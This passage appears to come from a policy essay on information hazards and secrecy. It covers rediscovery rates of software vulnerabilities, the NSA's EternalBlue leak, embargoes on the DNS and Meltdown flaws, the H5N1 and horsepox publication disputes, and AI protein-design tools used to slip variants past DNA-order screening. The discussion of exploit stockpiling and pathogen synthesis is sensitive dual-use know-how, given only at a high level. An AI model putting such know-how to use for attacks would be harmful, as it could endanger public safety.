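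For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet, and followed the participants for 18 months. Nearly half of the students who received only the access tool never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students also received four months of encouragement, including quizzes with cash prizes for answers they could find in foreign news. They began reading blocked news and continued after the prizes stopped. Their knowledge of events and their opinions of the government changed, but they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates.

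Even with free access, the students stayed away from the news because they weren't interested, so the experiment does not show that the censors' obstacles had stopped them. It does suggest that a small obstacle is enough to keep people from information they hardly want, and that arousing their curiosity can undo the obstacle's effect for a long time. People already wanted Instagram when it was blocked, and the block spurred them to seek it out. This is less likely to happen when censors block an unfamiliar site before anyone depends on it, or when a company quietly asks a website to remove an obscure file.

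Neither study concerned dangerous information. Students who ignore foreign news are a poor guide to how someone already looking for a gun design would behave. That person strongly wants the design, so even a large obstacle may do little to deter them.

### Passwords left in public code

Programmers often publish secrets by accident, which makes it possible to measure how quickly strangers could find them. On GitHub, a website where people store and share code, a programmer may upload a file containing a password or a key to a paid online service. Anyone who copies the key may be able to read the owner's data or run up charges on the owner's account.

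For *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves searched newly published GitHub files for nearly six months and examined a snapshot of 13% of the site's open-source projects. They looked for private encryption keys and the keys of 11 major services, which have recognisable formats. They found these keys in more than 100,000 projects, with thousands of new keys appearing every day.

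Their search usually found a new secret within about 20 seconds of its publication. Owners reacted much more slowly, and only about 12% of the secrets had disappeared after a day and 19% after 16 days. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to use the keys, so some may have been harmless. But they missed ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format, so the total number of leaks was certainly larger.

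The security company GitGuardian (2025), in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025*, counted 23.8 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2024, 25% more than the year before. It found that 70% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, so it has an interest in making the problem look large, but its count covers many more kinds of secret than the 2019 study did.

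Deleting the file is a poor remedy for a leaked key, because GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a project and an attacker with an automatic search may have copied the key within a minute. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes every copy useless. The AACS licensing body did the same with its discs. Since 2024 GitHub has also checked new public code by default and blocked uploads in which it recognises a secret, which prevents many leaks.

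### When removal is worth attempting

Removal is most likely to succeed when few people have copies. Few people had copies of Streisand's photograph before she sued, and a private request might have done her no harm. The Liberator files had already been downloaded more than 100,000 times when the State Department acted. An authority that expects to object to a release therefore has to prepare before the release, or use a form of managed access that never gives out copies.

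Large files are easier to contain because fewer people will store them and pass them on. At Corley's trial in 2000, the studios' expert downloaded DeCSS in seconds but needed about six hours to exchange one compressed film for another. File size now hardly hinders the sharing of films. It still gives some protection to larger files, such as leaked AI model weights, but authorities should not rely on this for long.

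Removal can also be worthwhile when the information will soon lose its value. If a software maker will have a patch ready in a week, taking down instructions for an attack could protect users during that week, even if copies eventually return. The authority only has to keep most attackers from finding a copy before the patch is ready. The same delay is much less useful for a gun design that will work for decades.

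Removing a file deters people less when they must make a lot of other effort to use it. Someone who wants to print a gun already has to get a printer, learn to use it and spend hours making the parts, so a few more minutes of searching will hardly matter. Someone who would click on a link out of curiosity may give up if the link is gone. Removal works best against harms that take almost no effort to cause, as long as the removal order doesn't make people curious.

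## How often software flaws were found twice before AI

Software gives researchers their best chance to measure rediscovery. Each flaw is at a particular place in a program, so researchers can usually tell whether two people have found the same one. Software makers log reports by date in a database called a bug tracker, and publicly known flaws get unique numbers in a shared catalogue called CVE. Many companies also pay outsiders bounties for reporting flaws. Finders rarely know whether someone else has already found the same flaw, so they report it anyway, and the duplicate reports stay on file, where researchers can count them.

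The studies that used these records cover the years before AI tools began finding the same flaws at the same time. A controller who relied on their rediscovery rates now would probably overestimate how long secrets will last.

### Is it worth looking for flaws?

The argument over rediscovery began with a doubt about the whole business of hunting for flaws. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that publishing a flaw has a certain cost, because attackers learn of it and many users take months to install the patch. Keeping quiet does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw too. The attacker can then use it in secret until somebody notices, after which the flaw becomes public anyway and the usual wave of attacks follows. By this reasoning, publishing reduces the expected harm only if

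p × (S + P) > P

Here p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, S is the harm from secret attacks and P is the harm from attacks after publication. If secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p has to be above 80%.

Nobody had measured p, so Rescorla estimated it from the pace of discovery. If a program has few flaws, finding and fixing them should soon make new ones scarce, so a pace that never slows implies a supply so large that two people will seldom find the same flaw. He looked for a slowdown in 1,391 flaws from a US government index and found little sign of one. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He concluded that p could be close to zero, and that the evidence did not justify the effort of finding and publishing flaws.

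Rescorla's estimate assumed that researchers were equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next. But people who search in similar ways tend to find the same easy flaws and miss most of the hard ones, so discoveries can continue steadily even while rediscovery is common. Rescorla accepted that something like this might be happening. He also warned that the index was of poor quality, and that faster patching would strengthen the case for publication by reducing P.

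A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) looked directly for duplicate discoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credited several people with the same flaw. He read the finders' reports and wrote to them to check that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws announced from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited anyone, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Ozment thought the true share was higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone and the counting stopped when it released a patch. Half of the 14 flaws had waited more than four months for a patch, which gave others more time to find them.

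Ozment also tested Rescorla's claim about the supply of flaws. He traced 39 flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD back through every change to its code, and two statistical models suggested that the flaws were running out. Other models might have fitted equally well. His later work with Stuart Schechter also found a decline, but a slower one.

He suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use the same tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and rush to look for any newly described type of flaw. They also follow each other to new targets. For example, between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software that processes image files.

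A rate of 7.7% is well above zero but does not by itself refute Rescorla's argument. If p were 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do 12 times as much harm as public ones for publication to be worthwhile. However, p covers the whole life of a flaw, and Ozment could usually observe only a few months of it. Automatic updates have also since become common, which reduces the harm from publication. The case for disclosure therefore depends at least as much on fast patching as on rediscovery.

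### Two answers in 2017

The question had become more urgent by 2017 because governments were collecting zero-days for spying and needed to know how long these flaws would stay secret. Two teams published estimates that year that differed by a factor of two or more.

Herr, Schneier and Morris collected 2,679 flaws from four products for *Taking Stock* (2017). Nearly all were of high or critical severity, which generally means that an attacker could run programs on the victim's computer or get around important restrictions. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it, even if one was the software maker's own security team. Of the flaws, 340 (12.7%) had more than one finder. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt traffic, but that figure is based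 on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. One flaw had 11 duplicate reports.

These are revised figures. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Risk Based Security (2017), used more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and his colleagues had trusted the "duplicate" labels in the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Some of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice, and others came from one person filing several reports. After the team checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. They also removed a section that applied their rates to the NSA's secret stock of flaws, because no public evidence shows how those flaws compare with the ones in a bug tracker.

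In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation studied a secret stock of 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits came from an anonymous research group that they call BUSBY. Governments use many of its products, and some of its staff have worked for governments. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and by the end of that period outsiders had publicly disclosed about 40% of the flaws behind them.

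To get a yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stock of exploits every 365 days and discards any that have become public. In the median year, the owner would have discarded 5.76%, which they rounded down to 5.7%. With a check every 90 days, the median was under 1%. They also estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

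The yearly rate and the average lifetime do not fit together well. If exploits died at a constant 5.7% a year, they would last about 17 years on average, and an average of 6.9 years would require a rate of more than 13%. The mismatch may arise partly because Ablon and Bogart calculated the lifetime from only 127 exploits. The yearly rate is also a median, which gives little weight to a few years in which many exploits died. The 5.7% figure is therefore less precise than it looks, even for BUSBY's own stock.

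Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy because the data are not public. This was the main complaint of Risk Based Security, which ran a database of software flaws. It also found it hard to believe that the rate could range from under 1% to 40%. That objection is weak, since the low figure covers 90 days and the high one 14 years. A more serious problem is that BUSBY withheld 20 to 30 exploits it considered too sensitive, and a group that supplies exploits has an interest in showing that they last.

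Risk Based Security assembled an open collection from Microsoft's bulletins to show how much the choice of data affects the result. In one case, nine researchers had found the same flaw. Open data also have problems, because Microsoft changed how it credited finders, which made duplicate discoveries harder to count from 2016 onwards.

The RAND study also compared a private stock of flaws only with public disclosures, whereas governments worry mainly about rival agencies and criminals who disclose nothing. Ablon and Bogart had no data on such rivals and assumed that they would find much the same flaws as the public did, which they admitted was "a weak assumption". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises the same problem with the comparison. The collision rate among rivals could be higher or lower than the study's estimate. Rival agencies attack similar targets with similar methods,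 which should make collisions more common, but an agency with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more, which could make them less common.

### Fourteen years of browser flaws

In the largest of these studies, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 25,000 reports about Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and about 6,000 about Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They removed repeat reports by the same person and separated flaws in stable versions, which the public uses, from flaws in development versions, which mainly testers use.

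In Chromium, 8.6% of flaws in stable versions and 4.3% of those in development versions were found by more than one person or group. In Firefox, the shares were 9.3% and 12.4%. Chromium's stable versions had 1,297 outside finders, compared with 198 for its development versions, and their flaws took an average of 81 days to patch, compared with 12. After accounting for these differences, Atefi and colleagues concluded that Chromium's stable flaws were harder to find than its development flaws, even though a larger share had a second finder. The likely reason is that testers had already removed the easy ones.

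They also calculated the chance of rediscovery on each day after the first report, using only the flaws still unpatched. The chance dropped sharply in the first few days and then stayed low for a long time. The mixture of easy and hard secrets in the earlier calculation would produce this pattern.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Time allowed for a second finder | Found again |
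|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws, 2002–2004 | Until the patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four products, 2009–2017 | Until the patch | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 secret exploits, 2002–2016 | One year | 5.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Flaws in stable browser versions, 2008–2022 | Until the patch | 8.6% (Chromium), 9.3% (Firefox) |

Only the RAND figure is a yearly rate. The others are shares of flaws that somebody reported again before the maker released a patch, which might take a week or two years. Herr and colleagues call their figures yearly, but if a flaw was patched after 30 days, only a second report within those 30 days counted.

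Herr and colleagues found that other people reported 6.9% of Chrome's flaws within a month of the first report. If nobody had patched the flaws and rediscovery had continued at that pace, others would have found about 58% of them within a year. The recorded share was 10.2%. Some of the difference arose because patching a flaw ended the count of its rediscoveries, and the rest because people found the easy flaws early. Atefi and colleagues found that daily rediscovery rates fell even among unpatched flaws, so the second cause was real. The yearly rate for unpatched Chrome flaws was therefore between 10% and 58%, and probably well below 58%.

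People stop reporting a flaw after a patch comes out, because they can no longer claim a bounty and would get hardly any credit. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project might release a patch within seven days, which leaves almost no time for duplicate reports. Attackers who find a flaw don't report it. In the Chromium records, Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws that attackers had used.

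Software makers also fail to record many of the duplicates they receive. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could reveal a website's private keys. They found it within days of each other, though it had been there for years. It is probably the best-known case of rediscovery in software, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so it is missing from the 340 duplicates that Herr and colleagues counted.

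BUSBY's flaws were probably harder to find than the average flaw in a bug tracker. Its researchers kept only flaws they could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest the researchers may also have searched differently. Many people who report flaws publicly find them by fuzzing, which automatically feeds random data to software until it crashes, while those who keep flaws secret may rely more on reading the code.

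A flaw's seriousness is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its most serious flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level down. In the browsers, however, Atefi and colleagues found that critical flaws were rediscovered more often than most. Critical flaws earn the largest bounties, so more people look for them, which may outweigh the difficulty of finding them.

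The studies' findings therefore conflict less than they seem to from the headline figures. Before AI, a flaw that a skilled team kept secret had perhaps a 5% to 15% chance of becoming public in a given year. A flaw that an ordinary bounty hunter had just reported was much more likely to be found again, especially in the first few weeks. All of these figures exclude flaws that rivals found and kept secret.

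### A guess before the deadline

The averages also apply only when nobody gives a hint. In 2008, a hint about a flaw in the internet's address system quickly led to its rediscovery.

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver requests the matching numerical address from other computers through the Domain Name System (DNS). The resolver puts a random number, one of 65,536 possibilities, on each request and accepts the first answer with the same number. An attacker could try to send people to a false website by guessing the number and replying before the real answer arrived. If the real answer arrived first, the resolver stored it, often for hours, and the attacker had to wait before trying again.

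Early in 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking for a series of addresses that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request started a new race, and a single win could let the attacker redirect all of example.com. Kaminsky told the main makers of DNS software, who met in secret in March and released their patches together on 8 July. The patches made resolvers send each question from a random port, a numbered channel on the computer, and accept an answer only if it came to the same port. This raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion.

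Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his talk on 6 August, to give network operators about a month to install the patches. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher who did not specialise in DNS, published a guess that was essentially right. Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, then posted a full explanation, apparently by accident. It soon took the post down, but copies had spread, and working attack code appeared within two days.

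Several competing companies had kept the secret for months, but it lasted only 13 days after the announcement. Dullien guessed the flaw without a leak. He could tell from the patches that it made forging answers easier, and from the scale of the operation that it was serious. Matasano's post then confirmed his guess. The 13 days still helped the operators who patched quickly, but anyone planning a similar embargo should assume that the most dangerous period starts when the patch is released.

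### Twenty years unnoticed, then several finders at once

Two flaws in computer processors, Meltdown and Spectre, stayed hidden for much longer. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can time how quickly the processor fetches different pieces of data and use those timings to work out what data it handled. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's protected memory on most Intel processors made since 1995. Spectre made other programs leak their own data, and it affected nearly every major make of processor.

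Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported both flaws to the processor companies in June 2017. Another group, including Paul Kocher, found Spectre independently. By December, teams at the German company Cyberus Technology and at Graz University of Technology in Austria had separately found Meltdown. If three finders had each been equally likely to succeed at any time in those 22 years, the chance of all three succeeding within the same six months would have been about 1 in 650.

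Shared knowledge is the most likely explanation for the timing. Over the previous few years, researchers had published many new ways to extract secrets from the cache, which made the next step easier for everyone in the field. In July 2017, the researcher Anders Fogh described his failed attempt to read protected memory in roughly this way.

The Graz team rediscovered Meltdown with an additional hint, which came from the people preparing the repair. Earlier in 2017 the team had published a defence against a different weakness, and this defence also happened to block Meltdown. When large companies hurried to add it to the Linux operating system, the team wondered why they were so interested and began to investigate.

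Anyone can see changes to Linux, and by the start of January 2018 outsiders had worked out from them that processors had a serious flaw. The companies therefore published on 3 January instead of 9 January as planned. The seven-month embargo had given the largest companies time to prepare, but in its last few weeks secrecy depended on nobody asking why so many engineers were rewriting the same part of Linux.

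### How the US government decides

Agencies that find flaws to use for spying face a harder choice than researchers who intend to report them. The NSA can use an unpatched flaw to break into a foreign computer, but the same flaw exposes American hospitals, banks and government offices. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. The "equities" are the agencies' competing interests.

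The process dates from about 2010, but officials said little about it until people suspected that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw. In April 2014 Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published nine questions for such decisions, which Ablon and Bogart list. Several concern the damage an adversary could do and the value of the intelligence. Another is "How likely is it that someone else will discover the vulnerability?" A further question is how likely the government would be to know if someone else were exploiting it.

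The White House published fuller rules in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of representatives from the intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, with a general preference for disclosure. If it keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. Some flaws are exempt, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners.

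If an agency keeps 50 flaws secret for a year, others will find about three of them at the RAND rate and about six at a rate of 12.7%. Ablon and Bogart thought the lower rate could make stockpiling reasonable, because disclosing a flaw that nobody else would find protects few people and gives up a useful tool. They also set out the opposing view that any chance of rediscovery is too high when the harm could be severe. Herr and colleagues wanted officials to examine the drawbacks of secrecy more rigorously.

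An average is of limited use to the board, which decides on one flaw at a time. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict whether an exploit had a long or short life, including the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the code was public. They found no significant ones, but with 127 exploits they could easily have missed a real difference. The annual review may also come too late, because most rediscoveries in the bug trackers happened within a month. If the agencies' flaws followed the same pattern, the most dangerous period would be over long before the board looked again.

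### EternalBlue

Even a perfect estimate of the rediscovery rate would not have prevented the NSA's worst loss, which was its exploit EternalBlue. The exploit let an intruder take over a computer through a flaw in Windows file sharing, without any action by the user. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years. At 5.7% a year, the chance that nobody else would find the flaw in that time was about three in four, so keeping it secret might have looked like a reasonable risk.

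In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools obtained from the NSA. Microsoft patched the flaw used by one of these tools, EternalBlue, in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. On 12 May criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June another attack that used EternalBlue, NotPetya, caused damage that the White House later put at about $10 billion. Many organisations had still not installed the patch when these attacks came.

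The leak also provides a little evidence about rediscovery. Herr and colleagues note that it included five serious flaws, only one of which others had found and used before. They warn against concluding much from that 20%, since nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the rest of its stock.

Agencies can also lose tools by using them. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that hackers linked to China had been using versions of some of the NSA's other tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the hackers might have captured the tools during an NSA attack and copied them. Each use of a secret flaw gives the target a chance to learn about it, and studies of independent discovery would not count flaws learned this way.

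Theft can also expose more flaws than rediscovery. If an agency holds 100 flaws, others will independently find about six of them in a year at the RAND rate, but a thief may take all 100 at once. A 6% yearly chance of such a theft therefore exposes as many flaws on average as rediscovery does. The thief also gets finished exploits, whereas BUSBY's researchers typically needed about three weeks to write one after finding a flaw. If the thief publishes the exploits, as the Shadow Brokers did, criminals who could not have found the flaws themselves can use them too.

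An agency can reduce this risk by holding fewer flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a few exploits for each product may be enough because exploits last so long, and the agency could report the other flaws to the makers. A thief would then find less to take, and the agency would lose little of its ability to spy.

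## Research on dangerous pathogens and biological design, 2011 to 2026

Biological hazards seldom have a quick repair like a software patch. Two teams of virologists faced this problem in 2011.

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to do so. That September, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different kind of experiment. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

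US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board, created after the 2001 anthrax attacks, could only give advice. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without details that could help someone make the virus. In Bostrom's terms, they wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals agreed, but *Science* insisted on a written government plan for giving the missing parts to "all those responsible scientists who request it".

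### The missing channel

The government never produced a workable plan. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to pass the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

US law made the task harder because, under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical because the teams had done their work in the open, and that export controls were the only middle option. But according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018), export controls would have blocked the government from sharing the details abroad. Many of the health officials who most needed the details worked in countries where H5N1 was circulating in birds. While two journals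 waited to publish, someone would have had to decide which officials qualified, check their identities and keep the material safe.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, after a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of both papers, along with new unpublished data.

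The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific corrections. The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's paper would soon help someone cause harm. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority disagreed because they did not think his viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

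They also disagreed about preparedness. The majority thought the results could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, that existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious strain before it spread, and that too much attention to the laboratory results might distract people from more important changes.

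Rediscovery seemed likely, because both teams had used well-known techniques and, as the NSABB noted, other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. The two teams had also reached the same general result at about the same time, which was good evidence that another expert laboratory could do so, but little evidence of whether a small terrorist group could.

Such a virus might also arise naturally. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", which creates a dilemma. Publishing the details helps people who want to misuse them, but withholding them makes it harder for health officials to watch for a natural pandemic strain. Publication does not help a wild virus evolve, so if nature were the only threat, the argument for publishing would be easy.

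According to Berns, the board lacked a practical alternative, so its reversal is weak evidence that the details were safe to publish. All 18 voting members, including the dissenters, agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive research with people who legitimately needed it.

A later case showed the harm in withholding details without such a channel. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They published their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also severely limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, so the secrecy had prolonged a false alarm.

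### An export licence for a scientific paper

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, and it regarded export control as its only means of stopping Fouchier. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier needed an export licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Many scientists called this censorship. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

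Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would need permits in future. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asked whether the annulment left the government's position intact or sent the whole debate back to the start.

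The licence requirement allowed the Dutch government to delay or stop the paper, but gave it no way to release the details only to selected readers. Stopping the paper would also have kept the details from foreign health officials.

### Horsepox and what experts already knew

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox virus using DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is closely related to the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it, and hardly anyone is now immune. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the smallpox virus. The horsepox result suggested that somebody might be able to make smallpox virus without stealing a sample.

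News of the work came out well before the details. Evans described it at a WHO meeting in November 2016, and the drug company that had paid for it issued a press release in March 2017. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, according to *How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018). A third rejection would have withheld the details, but the announcements had already revealed that such a virus could be made.

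Evans defended the paper by arguing that it revealed little. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," he said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. He said many other scientists could have made the virus without a blueprint. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, cite earlier papers on related viruses and say that the work remains difficult and takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have.

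The defence gives too little weight to the value of proof. Many people had thought it infeasible to synthesise a virus of this family, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* reports that Evans had told the WHO for years that it was possible and wanted to prove it. If he needed to prove it, the feasibility of the synthesis was not common knowledge, and the proof itself could encourage others, as the first nuclear explosion did.

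Publishing the details of a method matters even when experts could work them out. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that the horsepox paper showed how to deal with obstacles that anyone trying to make smallpox would meet. He quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research, as saying, "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists saw no major technical advance in the paper, but Inglesby still thought it unwise to put the full instructions in one place.

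Publicity also reached people who would never have read the earlier papers. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that anyone familiar with synthetic biology knew scientists had assembled genomes much larger than that of horsepox. Few other people would have connected that work with deadly viruses until news reports about horsepox explained the link.

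Lewis and colleagues mention horsepox only in passing, but their general argument works as a reply to Evans's defence. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and say the most hazardous information is the piece that is hardest to find. If that piece is practical skill, which papers seldom convey, a published method reveals less than it seems to. DiEuliis and Gronvall similarly thought that the horsepox paper might help only people who already had experience. Still, less skilled people can be stopped by lacking a piece that experts find easily, until publicity points them to it.

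A result can therefore be well known in the field and still be new to the people who would gain most from it. A state laboratory with virus specialists probably learned little from the paper, and an amateur could not have used it. The paper was most useful to capable biologists who had not worked with these viruses, and Endy's remark suggests that there was a real gap in their knowledge.

Evans's team might have obtained the same benefits with less risk. The team wanted to test horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine, and Inglesby argues that it could have done so without publishing how it made the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample and later said it would have shared it. However, Lentzos reports that the CDC would not have let the team use the sample commercially, and Noyce and Evans say they made their own virus partly so that they could do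 so. They also hoped such methods would help scientists design treatments for cancer.

Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper's risks at the team's request, and a *PLOS* committee decided that the benefits outweighed them. But Inglesby notes that the committee's deliberations are not public, and that one willing journal can publish a paper that the others have refused, which is another form of the unilateralist's curse.

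Lentzos wants researchers, funders and publishers to prove that a project is not dangerous, rather than weigh uncertain risks against uncertain benefits. This would correct a bias, because the people who expect credit for a paper often judge its risks. But nobody can prove that biological research will never help an attacker, so a strict version of the rule would block much useful work. A review before the experiment begins seems more practical, because the researchers can still change the plan and have no result to withhold yet.

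### A repair before publication

The horsepox paper also prompted the US government and the DNA industry to look for ways to strengthen screening of DNA orders. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences before filling it. Screening was voluntary in 2018, and *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* estimated that about 20% of the market did not screen orders. The list is itself a hazard because anyone who reads it learns what experts fear. The same article proposed encrypting both the list and the orders, so that a company could check an order without reading the list or revealing its customer's secrets.

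In late 2023 Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann began testing whether someone could evade this screening with AI tools for designing proteins. Such tools can help scientists develop medicines, and many are free to download. Working only on computers, the researchers used them to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran these through screening software. Thousands went undetected (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*).

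The researchers treated the result like a zero-day vulnerability in software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they recruited people across the industry under strict confidentiality, including Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software. Wittmann and colleagues worked with four DNA companies to test the screening tools and write patches. The patched tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that computer models predicted were most likely to still be harmful. Nobody had made the proteins, so those predictions were untested.

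The team described its process and results in a preprint in December 2024 and published the full study in *Science* in October 2025. By then companies had installed the patches. This was possible because a few companies run most of the screening and can update their software quickly. By contrast, no small group could have protected the world from H5N1 before *Science* and *Nature* published the bird flu papers.

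A short period of secrecy also made sense because others might soon have found the same weakness. The design tools were public, and anyone could have tried using them to defeat the screening, so the team could not count on having years to finish its work.

The patches still missed about 3% of the variants judged most likely to work, and some companies might not have installed them. The team therefore withheld the sensitive material from publication and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva, which offers the managed access that the US government could not arrange in 2012. NTI, which published Carter and Butchello's framework, helped found IBBIS.

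Anyone can read the *Science* article, which explains the weakness in general terms and reports how well the tools performed before and after the repair. IBBIS sorts the remaining material into tiers by hazard, with sensitive technical data in the middle and the software that produced the variants at the top. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign a use agreement that can forbid them to share the material. IBBIS can release material when the risk has fallen, and another organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. No agency had wanted this job in 2012, a problem the project dealt with by giving IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service.

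Controlling access to the withheld material was easier than it would have been for the bird flu details. Few people have a good reason to see the material, and most of them develop or test screening software. The bird flu details might have been useful to health officials in dozens of countries, some of which would have resented applying to a foreign committee.

Any such committee can also be unfair. Carter and Butchello recommend transparent and consistent criteria, so that responsible users are not shut out. Many flu researchers already share genetic data through GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms. Some scientists have complained that it suspended them without a clear explanation.

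IBBIS cannot prevent somebody from repeating the work with public tools. Anyone who tries can also learn from the preprint that the approach has already worked, so this would be hinted rediscovery. Withholding the material may therefore protect the public for only a few years, but the system has since been at least partly repaired.

### A warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists took the opposite approach and publicised a danger that nobody could yet create. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things consistently use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists warned in *Science*, and in a technical report of about 300 pages, that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria. Natural predators might also be unable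 to control them, so they could spread widely. The scientists recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

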